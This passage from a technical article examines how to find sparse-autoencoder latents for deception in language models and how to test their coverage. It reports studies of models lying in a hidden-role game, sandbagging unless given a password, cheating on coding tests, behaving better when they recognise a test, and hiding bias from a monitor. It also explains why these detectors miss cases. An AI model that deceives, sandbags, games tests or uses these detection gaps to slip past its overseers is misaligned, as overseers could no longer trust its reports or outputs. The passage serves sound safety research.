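An investigator can also fit a classifier limited to a few latents, such as five, instead of ranking latents separately. SAEBench uses this method to test whether a dictionary represents a property with a small number of latents. The method is poorly suited to compiling a complete list because, if two latents fire on the same lies, the second adds nothing to the classifier's accuracy and may be left out.

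Both methods also need examples of deception, and a latent that does not activate on any of them gets no score. The honest texts must otherwise resemble the deceptive ones, or latents for length or computer code will rank highly.

### Neighbours and effects

Once investigators have one relevant latent, they can look for others with similar decoder directions. They compute the cosine similarity between that latent's direction and every other latent's, read about the closest ones, and repeat the search from any that are relevant. This can find latents with unexpected labels. But the search can only reach latents connected to the first by a chain of similar directions, so it would miss a kind of deception that the model represents along a separate direction. It could also miss an absorbing latent, whose direction may contain only a little of the general one.

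The fourth method ranks latents by their effect on behaviour. Changing each latent in turn and running the model again would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effect from a gradient. Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers a false answer to the true one. If latent $i$ has strength $z_i$ on one input and $z_i'$ on a comparison input, the estimate is

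$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i' - z_i) .$$

The second factor is zero for any latent that fires equally on both inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a ranking of this kind to Gemma Scope dictionaries for 26 layers, which together have 425,984 latents. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of these (2.5% to 7.3%) get a score on each example. A latent that represents the listener's beliefs might be necessary for a lie, but it would score zero if it fired just as strongly before an honest answer.

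Ranking latents one at a time can also fail when latents are redundant. If either of two latents is enough to produce a lie, removing only one doesn't prevent the lie, so both look unimportant. Testing pairs would reveal this, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs.

### The Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether latents with deception-related labels fire when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which three Liberals try to keep a hidden Fascist Leader from being elected President. The Leader has one ally and wins immediately if elected. Each model read a prepared transcript of the first five rounds and the start of the sixth, in which it played the Leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying but included a statement that nobody enforced this.

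All 38 models tested lied at least once, though each had only 2 to 30 trials. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the results are not evidence that models lie spontaneously. But the lies were indisputable, because the transcript stated the model's true role.

For Gemma 2, the researchers used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents and searched its labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The main results were:

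| Latent | Label | During most lies in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma's latents on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and lied to hide its use of inside information.

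The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, from lying in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Using a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire, they chose more than 100 latents with labels about deception, concealment and related ideas, and turned them down or up. The model either kept claiming to be a snail or gave incoherent answers. But turning down latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

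An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together sometimes prevented the lie but made the text badly incoherent. Raising a latent labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum produced guilty confessions, though searching the labels for deception would not have found it. Raising a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not.

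### Why the latents stayed silent

One possible explanation is that the labels are wrong. This is easy to check, because a latent for deception and betrayal should fire on new stories about betrayal. The success with bananas suggests that some of Goodfire's labels are accurate, but it is weak evidence about labels for concepts as abstract as deception.

The dictionaries may also lack the relevant latents, a possibility DeLeeuw and colleagues raise. A dictionary with 16,000 latents is small. One test would be to compare the Leader's false claim to be a Liberal with the same claim from a player who is one. If the original activations distinguish the two cases but no combination of latents does, the dictionary has lost the information. The researchers leave further controls like this to future work.

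The third explanation is that the labels are right but describe topics. A latent for deception may fire on passages about liars, but a lie is usually about something else. In one speech, Gemma 2 claimed to be a Liberal and praised transparency and open government, so the speech contained little that a latent about betrayal would respond to. The secrecy latent fits this explanation too. The game is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the latent might fire just as strongly when an honest player speaks.

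The third explanation seems the most natural, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The full prompt describes the game as one of deception and discusses the rule against lying, so a latent for the topic should fire there. If the silent latents didn't fire on those words either, their labels would be wrong even as descriptions of a topic. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't say whether they checked the whole prompt or only the model's speech. The model might also treat a lie in a game as a legitimate move, like a bluff in poker, and have other latents for lies that break somebody's trust.

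The steering experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppressing an inactive latent has no effect, so if Llama's deception latents were inactive during the lies, suppressing them could not have stopped the lies. Suppressing latents that were active at the time, whatever their labels, would have been more informative.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried the comparison method, which doesn't depend on labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and ranked latents by how much their activity differed between responses where it made the trade and responses where it refused. Patterns of latent activity separated the two groups clearly, but the latents with the largest differences were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Trading on inside information is not in itself a lie,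 and only one group of responses carried out trades, so these latents would separate the groups even if the model had no feature for deception.

### Latents in models that hide their abilities

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which deceives the people who rely on the result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two, but classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase.

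The auditors did not use SAEs during the contest. Afterwards, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers examined the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, using Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both were made from. They counted how often each latent was among the ten most active on 100 ordinary requests. The table shows four latents from the resulting lists. A dash means the latent was not among that model's ten most frequent.

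| Label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful explanatory language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
| The assistant should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |

One might expect errors, hedging and refusal from a model that is holding something back. The original Llama's list mostly concerned reasoning, formatting and finishing an answer. Taylor and colleagues think these differences could have made the auditors suspicious even if they had not been able to see the original model.

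But the method would also have flagged a model that was not sandbagging. On the tests, the original Llama's most active latent was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. The researchers could not measure how often such false alarms would occur, because the three honest models in the contest came from other originals, and they had no dictionaries for them. The Indonesian latent is another reason for caution, since nothing about sandbagging would lead one to expect it. Fine-tuning may have changed what some latents respond to, in which case labels written for the original model would no longer be accurate.

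In Cedar, a more specific latent, for acknowledging that information might be incorrect, fired more on the tests than on ordinary requests, especially without the password. But it was not among the most active latents, and its strength corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was sandbagging. In Oak, the password made no significant difference. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" over whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. They did not test whether changing any of these latents restored a model's performance, which would have been stronger evidence than the labels.

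In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which the investigator did not know the answer. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them with various tools. The SAE tool showed the agent the 50 most active latents at each position in 50 general prompts, after discarding positions where the latents had no common theme. Overall, the SAE tool gave little benefit.

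The SAE did help the agent identify one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with that behaviour, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and in 1 of 16 without it. The agent asked about AI governance because it had seen latents about it. Some other tools did better, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with one that generated many varied openings for the model to complete.

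Finding a relevant latent may not be enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE tool displayed a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the cheating. A person might have done better, though the latent's label does not mention cheating.

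### Searching for awareness of being tested

One part of situational awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes an attempt to find and suppress the model's representations of being tested before its release. The team chose them in three stages:

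1. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared latent activity in an early version of the model with activity in the final one. From the latents whose activity on safety tests had risen most, they chose four, which they labelled as fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety.
2. They added six latents by methods they call "ad-hoc". Some were active when the model remarked that it was being tested. Others had directions similar to the vectors in the next stage. Their labels include fantasy, living in a simulation or dream, and lessons or tests from fate or God.
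3. They made four more vectors without the SAE by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

Searching the labels for "evaluation" would have found none of the ten latents, and searching for "test" would have found only the one about fate or God. The choice of latents also depended on judgement. The latent whose activity rose most on scenarios about financial crime was for sexual role-play, and the team did not include it. Role-play is a kind of pretence, like fiction, so the boundary of this concept is as unclear as that of deception.

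The team tested the vectors on 100 scenarios in which the model could do something harmful for its own benefit. Normally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it was being tested in over 80% of them and never took the harmful action. Suppressing any of the vectors made such remarks significantly less common. Suppressing some vectors led the model to take the harmful action in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though most vectors had an effect of 5% or less, or none. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents reduced the remarks less and led to no harmful actions. The effect was a few percent at most in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, and zero in the set about financial crime.

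These results suggest that evaluation awareness accounts for some of the model's good behaviour. The team could not rule out that the vectors also contained something about ethics, in which case suppressing them might have weakened the model's principles directly. The first four latents also poorly predicted what the model did without intervention. Among responses from an earlier version of the model that did not mention a test, the latents' activity only weakly distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones. Other latents for evaluation awareness and unrelated causes might each explain some of the remaining variation.

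Anthropic does not claim that the list was complete. In the card, it describes the vectors as ones that the team had some reason to suspect might represent or support evaluation awareness. It also reports finding no latents related to deception or secrecy when it compared the versions, but calls these experiments "far from airtight". Such a comparison finds only latents whose activity changes, so it would have missed a deception latent that was equally active in both versions.

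In 2026, Anthropic also suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and included tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that this caused "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. According to the newsletter, the model mentioned tests less often, but the intervention had little effect, with some qualification, on its unspoken awareness. If so, the chosen vectors did not capture everything about the concept.

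For Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, Anthropic again measured and suppressed awareness of being tested that the model did not express. An unofficial summary by hugobowne in *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the company used gradients to identify latents with important effects, including ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Using gradients makes the search depend less on labels, but it can still miss latents that compensate for one another.

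### Knowing when to stop

When a search stops finding new latents, it may have found all the relevant ones in the dictionary, or only those that the method can find. For example, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing versions of the model produced four latents, and other methods then produced six more. If the activity of those six had not risen during training, an investigator using only the first method could have read far down the ranking without reaching them.

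Scoring every latent in the dictionary can still miss relevant ones. A computer can calculate how differently each of the 65,536 latents activates on deceptive and honest text, but the scores depend on which texts are used. A latent for lies about bank accounts will score zero if none of the texts contains such a lie.

An investigator could check a random sample of the latents that the search rejected. Suppose they examine 500 of about 65,000 and find none that are relevant. They can conclude with 95% confidence only that the search missed fewer than about 390 relevant latents. To show that it missed fewer than ten, they would have to examine about 17,000 latents, a quarter of the dictionary. This also assumes that they would recognise a relevant latent when they saw it, and the agent in *AuditBench* failed to recognise the one for programming problems.

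Comparing two searches takes less work. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If a search of the labels finds 30 latents, a comparison of texts finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the same reasoning gives an estimate of

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

relevant latents. The two searches found 38 different ones, so about 12 would remain.

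The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a relevant latent's chance of being on the other. Both methods may find strongly firing latents more easily, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the labels lead mostly to latents about the topic of deception, while the comparison finds latents that are active during lies, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate will also leave out any latent that neither method can detect, however many times the investigator repeats both searches.

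## Tests of how fully a concept is covered

Comparing two searches can suggest how many relevant latents an investigator has yet to find, but it cannot show whether some kind of deception has no latent. Testing for that requires starting from labelled examples of deception and measuring how many of them the latents account for.

### Coverage when the right answers are known

Coverage is easiest to test on a model whose subject people can describe completely. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. The researchers could therefore list properties that the model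 evidently represents. The chess list has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3.

Their coverage score measures how well single latents match these properties:

1. Count a latent as "on" when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest strength it reaches.
2. Calculate how well each latent detects each property, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
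3. Keep the best latent's score for each property and average these scores over the catalogue $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t; g).$$

A second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property. For each property, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent for which the property is present at least 95% of the time the latent is on. On another 1,000 games, they predict the property whenever any of those latents is on. The score is the average F1 of these predictions over all boards. The table gives the best results for each method.

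| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Latents that are precise but narrow would explain why the chess dictionaries do much better on reconstruction than on coverage. Suppose three latents each fire only on a different 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has an F1 score of only 0.46, but together they detect 90% of the positions, for a score of 0.95. An investigator who kept only the best latent for each property would lose much of what the dictionary contains.

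The probes' scores show that the activations contain nearly all the information about the board. The dictionaries score lower, so this way of reading the latents loses some of that information, though Karvonen and colleagues stress that combining the latents differently might give a different result.

The random model is a useful baseline because a coverage score can be well above zero by chance. A latent that is always on has recall 1 and precision equal to the property's frequency $p$, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.33 for a property present on a fifth of boards.

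Dictionaries with 8,192 latents had higher coverage scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and how well the model's predictions were preserved.

Even a perfect score would apply only to properties in the catalogue. The researchers also tested strategic properties, such as a pinned piece, which they chose using their own knowledge of chess, and they acknowledge that such a list may leave out things the model represents. An investigator could write a catalogue for deception too, with entries such as fraud, flattery and false alibis. The score would measure how well the dictionary covers that catalogue. It would equal coverage of the model's own deception features only if the catalogue matched those features.

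### Joint recall

A similar calculation works for one concept at a time. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, first calculate each latent's precision on labelled examples. They keep the set $S_\tau$ of latents whose precision is at least $\tau$. Their recall measure, which we can call joint recall, is the share of positive examples on which at least one of these latents fires:

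$$\text{joint recall} = P\big(z_i > 0 \text{ for some } i \in S_\tau \,\big|\, \text{the concept is present}\big).$$

Suppose an investigator has 100 deceptive passages and 100 honest ones, and requires a precision of at least 80%. Three latents qualify:

| Latent | Deceptive passages | Honest passages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in general | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| False reassurance | 40 | 10 | 80% |
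| Fraudulent bank messages | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The latent for false reassurance shares 30 of its deceptive passages with the general latent and adds 10 new ones. The latent for bank messages shares only 2 and also adds 10. Together the three latents fire on 70 of the 100 deceptive passages, a joint recall of 70%. The bank latent adds as much as the one for false reassurance, although it would rank far lower in a list ordered by how many deceptive passages each latent detects.

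The group can be less precise than any of its members. If the three latents fire on different honest passages, they produce 23 false alarms in total, and the group's precision is 70 out of 93, or 75%. Tan and colleagues saw a larger drop in a small model that plays a puzzle game, where it must work out by trial and error which bucket each shape belongs in. With $\tau$ at 0.8, the latents chosen for the four buckets had an average joint recall of 100% but a group precision of 51%. For the four shapes, recall was 79% and precision 72%. Joint recall can therefore be misleading when reported without the group's precision.

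Joint recall can also help to separate gaps in the dictionary from failures of the search. Suppose the investigator's list consists of the three latents in the example, and adding every other sufficiently precise latent in the dictionary would raise joint recall from 70% to 90%. The search then missed latents that cover 20 more passages. No sufficiently precise latent fires on the last 10, which may contain a kind of deception that the dictionary has no latent for.

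That comparison is valid only if the investigator chooses the latents using one set of passages and measures recall on another. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents that are unrelated to deception, and each fires on three of the 200 passages at random. By chance, about 123 of them would fire only on deceptive passages and so have a precision of 100%. Together, those latents would fire on about 98 of the 100 deceptive passages. On new passages, they would fire on honest ones as often as on deceptive ones.

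The required precision also depends on the mix of examples. The general latent fires on half of the deceptive passages and a tenth of the honest ones. In the balanced set, 83% of the passages it fires on are deceptive. If only one passage in a thousand were deceptive, that share would fall to about 0.5%.

A joint recall near 100% on new passages shows that the latents together respond to nearly all deception of the kinds in the test. It doesn't show whether they represent one feature or several, and Tan and colleagues point out that combining latents in this way can hide redundancy. It also doesn't show that the latents respond to the deception itself, since they might respond to a topic that all the deceptive passages share. Tan and colleagues tested the measure on shapes and buckets, and using it for deception is still only a proposal.

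### Coverage by direction

One can also test whether the latents' directions can be combined to form the direction of a labelled concept. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, did this for models that classify images. They took concept directions $v_k$ from a model trained on human labels and rebuilt each one from the latents' decoder directions $d_i$, using only positive amounts $\alpha_{ki}$ and a penalty that favours using few latents. Their coverage score is

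$$\frac{\sum_k \big\|\sum_i \alpha_{ki}\, d_i\big\|^2}{\sum_k \|v_k\|^2}.$$

A dictionary with random directions can score higher than a trained one, so the score is not a reliable sign of whether a dictionary has all the concepts or lacks some. On photographs of birds, a random dictionary scored 0.65 with one image model, and a trained dictionary scored 0.25. With another image model and a broader set of pictures, they scored 0.91 and 0.01, respectively. This is probably because random directions spread over the whole space, so combinations of them can reach almost anything, whereas training concentrates the latents' directions.

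The trained dictionary did better than the random one on other measures. On the bird photographs, for example, a linear formula using the strengths of all the latents explained 96% of the variance in the labelled concepts' scores, compared with 85% for the random one. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. An investigator who rebuilt a deception direction from a few hundred latents would have to check whether the same number of random directions could rebuild it just as well.

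### The gap to a probe

The next test compares the chosen latents with everything in the activations:

1. On labelled training examples, fit a classifier that uses only the strengths of the latents in a set $S$.
2. Fit a probe to the full activations of the same examples.
3. Compare the two on new examples, including some that differ from the training examples in language, topic or style.

Researchers usually score both by their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The gap is

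$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}(\text{full activations}) - \text{AUC}(\text{latents in } S).$$

If a probe on the model's activations does much better than a classifier on the chosen latents, the activations contain usable information about the concept that the classifier cannot get from those latents. That information may be in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Similar performance on the tested examples is good evidence of coverage only if the probe itself does well.

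Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 datasets. For each one, they chose the 16 or 128 latents in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. Using more latents generally gave better results. They then added the latents as an option alongside several kinds of classifier for the full activations, and used held-out examples to pick the best option for each dataset. The latents were picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than without them. The latents also did not help on average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

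In one of their cases, a latent for living rooms detected English texts containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. If a deception latent had the same limitation, a test with only English examples would miss it.

The comparison also depends on the strength of the probe, because a weak probe makes a list of latents look more complete than it is. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the latents draw on every token of a text and the probe only on the last one, the latents won on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% when the probe could use every token too. In a separate post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

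Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a concept closer to deception, the harmful intent of a user's prompt. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with added text designed to get around the model's safeguards. The final test used other collections of prompts and different added text. A probe on the full activations had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 even on these unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training prompts well. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. If the team had tested only familiar kinds of prompt, 20 latents would have seemed to be enough.

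The team suspected that its dictionaries had seen too few conversations, as the frequency rule would suggest. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team offers several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, or the dictionary may lack some of those features or represent them impurely. A classifier that uses few latents may also, like a probe, rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. The size of the gap does not indicate which of these is responsible.

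### Why a match over all latents is not enough

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. A later study found the two about equal. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. One classifier used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and the other used all 131,072 latents of a dictionary for that layer. The table gives the AUC for their simplest kind of classifier and an optimistic upper bound.

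| Lie | Activations | All latents | Upper bound from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The classifier trained on latents scores about as well as the one trained on activations, but mostly because both do badly. On three of the four kinds of lie, both are close to guessing or worse, and any two classifiers that guess will have similar scores. On the last kind, they tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. For the upper bound, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained a new probe on the activations at that point, using half of each test set. The new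 probe's higher scores suggest that the model has information about the lies in the test sets that the other two classifiers, trained on different lies, did not find.

Even if both classifiers had been excellent, a match over all the latents would not show that a short list is enough. If a probe reads deception along a direction $v$, its result on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} (v \cdot d_i)\, z_i .$$

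The right-hand side is a linear classifier over all $M$ latents, in which latent $i$ has the weight $v \cdot d_i$. Any dictionary that preserves the deception direction in its reconstruction can therefore match the probe, whatever its latents represent. For example, thousands of latents for banks, grammar and courtrooms might each contribute a small part of the direction.

An investigator could test a short list by gradually increasing the number of latents and recording how many the classifier needs to perform almost as well as a good probe on unfamiliar examples. If 12 latents are enough, the list is adequate for classification, but it may still be incomplete because such classifiers tend to leave out redundant latents.

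### Probing what the list leaves behind

Instead of testing the listed latents, one can remove them and test what remains. Each activation has three parts:

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i}_{\text{listed latents}} + \underbrace{c + \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i}_{\text{other latents}} + \underbrace{e}_{\text{error}} .$$

To test dictionary coverage, roughly, the investigator trains a new probe on the error $e$ and checks whether the dictionary has left out something related to deception. Another new probe, trained on the contribution of the latents not on the list, roughly tests search recall. If it can detect deception, the dictionary contains relevant information that is missing from the list.

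The probes have to be new, since one trained on the original activations may fail on the remainder only because its own direction is gone, even though another direction still separates deceptive from honest text. Moustafa and colleagues used a related method on the activations of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, repeatedly training a classifier and removing the direction it used. On lies about the model's identity, the score was 0.82 at the deeper of two layers, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary classifier. They interpret their results as a sign that the information about deception is partly spread over many directions.

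Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a version of the error test for harmful intent. They trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction and compared it with a probe on the original activations. The probe on the reconstruction was worse by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 when the SAE had further training on chat data. So the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, but the loss was visible only on unfamiliar prompts. Probing the error directly would be a stricter test, because the error can contain information that the reconstruction also keeps.

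A probe may succeed on the remainder even when the list is complete. For example, the L1 penalty might make a deception latent fire too weakly by $\lambda/2$. Subtracting the latent's contribution would then leave $\lambda/2$ along its direction whenever the feature is strong enough for the latent to fire, and nothing when the feature is absent. This difference is small, but a probe could easily detect it because it is so regular. The investigator can avoid the problem by projecting the listed directions out of the activations, but that works only for short lists. In Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 latents could span the whole activation space, and removing their directions would then leave nothing to probe.

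As in a search for latents, the deceptive and honest examples need to match in length, tone and topic. If the probes then fail on both the other latents and the error, the listed latents account for everything a linear probe can use to tell these examples apart. A nonlinear classifier, or a linear probe on other examples, might still find more.

### Removing latents and testing behaviour

A removal test can also measure the model's behavior. The investigator subtracts the listed latents' contributions while the model runs, leaving the other latents and the reconstruction error in place, and compares how often the model deceives with and without those contributions. As a control, the investigator removes equally active latents chosen at random.

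If the model deceives as often as before after the listed latents are removed, the list fails the test, because what remains is enough to produce the deception. If the model stops deceiving, some of the removed latents were necessary, but the list may still be far from complete. Suppose a lie depends on one latent for what the listener believes and another for the falsehood itself. Removing either one would prevent the lie, so a list with only one of them would pass.

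Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception repeatedly from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. The study defines deception as giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one, and uses 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Each of ten cycles had three steps:

1. Score every latent by its highest strength on false statements divided by its average strength on true ones.
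2. Remove up to 50 latents with the highest scores, stopping earlier if the model became too much worse at predicting text.
3. Train the model further on false statements alone, then measure the deception score and the model's general language ability.

The deception score dropped sharply after each removal but returned during the further training, often to a higher level than before, and showed no lasting decline over the ten cycles. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, which means its predictions got worse. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread widely through the model and entangled with its other abilities.

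The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. The third step teaches the model to produce false statements, so their return does not show that the removal missed anything. The deception score measures the activity of latents rather than how often the model answers falsely. It counts removed latents as zero, so some of the drop after each removal is automatic.

The method of choosing latents is another weakness. Suppose a latent behaves identically on true and false statements, usually staying at zero but occasionally reaching 5, with an average of 0.05. Its score is $5/0.05 = 100$, so the method could select it even though it has nothing to do with deception. Removing random latents as a control would have helped reveal this, and Kapelko lists that as future work. Since perplexity rose mostly during the further training, there should also be a second control in which the model is trained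 on false statements without removing any latents.

A list of a concept's latents may become outdated when the model changes. In the study, Kapelko at first kept blocking the same latents after further training, and perplexity jumped to 120. The training had changed the model's activations so much that the old dictionary no longer fitted them.

Anthropic's removal test for situational awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a better control, because Anthropic also suppressed random latents. But it measured awareness by the model's remarks about being tested, and the later account of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that such remarks can become rarer while unspoken awareness hardly changes. A removal test should therefore also measure the concept in a way that doesn't depend on the model mentioning it.

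### Deciding which examples are deceptive

All these tests need labels. In chess, anyone can check whether there is a knight on f3, but it can be hard to decide from a transcript whether a model is deceiving somebody. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need. It focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling this requires claims about what a model believes and wants, and the paper describes three difficulties.

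The behaviour may be a reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can look for strategy by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes with what the listener believes. This takes work even in a simple case. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a way that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly.

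The model may also be treating its prompt as an instruction to play a role, with no intention of misleading anyone. Researchers often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying, because ordinary assistants seldom lie otherwise. Examples include the game with the hidden Fascist Leader and the test in which Moustafa and colleagues' model tries to convince a user that it is human.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new context may have changed its belief. If its belief changed, the new statement is sincere and belongs with the honest examples.

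Because of these difficulties, a list of features can score well and still miss the concept that matters. Suppose 95 of the 100 passages labelled deceptive are role-play and five are strategic deception. A list could have a joint recall of 95% and miss all five. Probing the remainder has the same problem, because the new probe learns whatever separates the passages labelled deceptive from the others.

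Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider five ways around the problem. Researchers could label statements the model believes are false, without trying to establish intent. Moustafa and colleagues took this approach in their test sets, but it still requires researchers to know what the model believes. Labels could also come from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. Researchers could train models to deceive, as in the sandbagging contest, but a model that does badly without a password may again be following a reflex. The remaining options are to collect deception that occurs in ordinary use, or to hope that detectors developed on simple lies also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues think all of these could help but none seems sufficient alone.

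Wrong labels can also make an accurate latent look inaccurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of a well-known dataset. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Similarly, a latent that fired only on strategic deception would seem to miss nearly every case in a test made up of role-play labeled as deception, and an investigator who trusted the labels might drop it from the list.

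## What an incomplete list can support in a safety argument

After these tests, an investigator will probably have a useful but incomplete list of deception latents. How much the gaps matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the list. The strongest conclusion is that the model is not deceiving anyone when all the latents on the list are inactive.

### The argument from silence

This conclusion needs four premises. The main objection follows each one:

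1. Whenever the model deceives somebody, at least one sparse feature for deception is present at the layer the investigator inspects. *Objection:* the model may work deception out from more general features, or represent it at another layer.
2. The dictionary has a latent for each of these features. *Objection:* the model's own deception may be too rare in the SAE's training text to get one.
3. The investigator has found all of these latents. *Objection:* searches tend to find latents whose labels or example texts the investigator expected, and to miss ones like the latent for inner conflict.
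4. Each latent fires whenever its feature is present. *Objection:* a more specific latent may have absorbed some of the cases.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because any act of deception would involve a feature that has a latent, and that latent would be on the list and would fire. The argument holds even if the latents also fire on things other than deception. But if the list were broad enough to satisfy the premises, its latents would probably also fire on crime novels, court reports and warnings about fraud, so it would be rare for none of them to fire.

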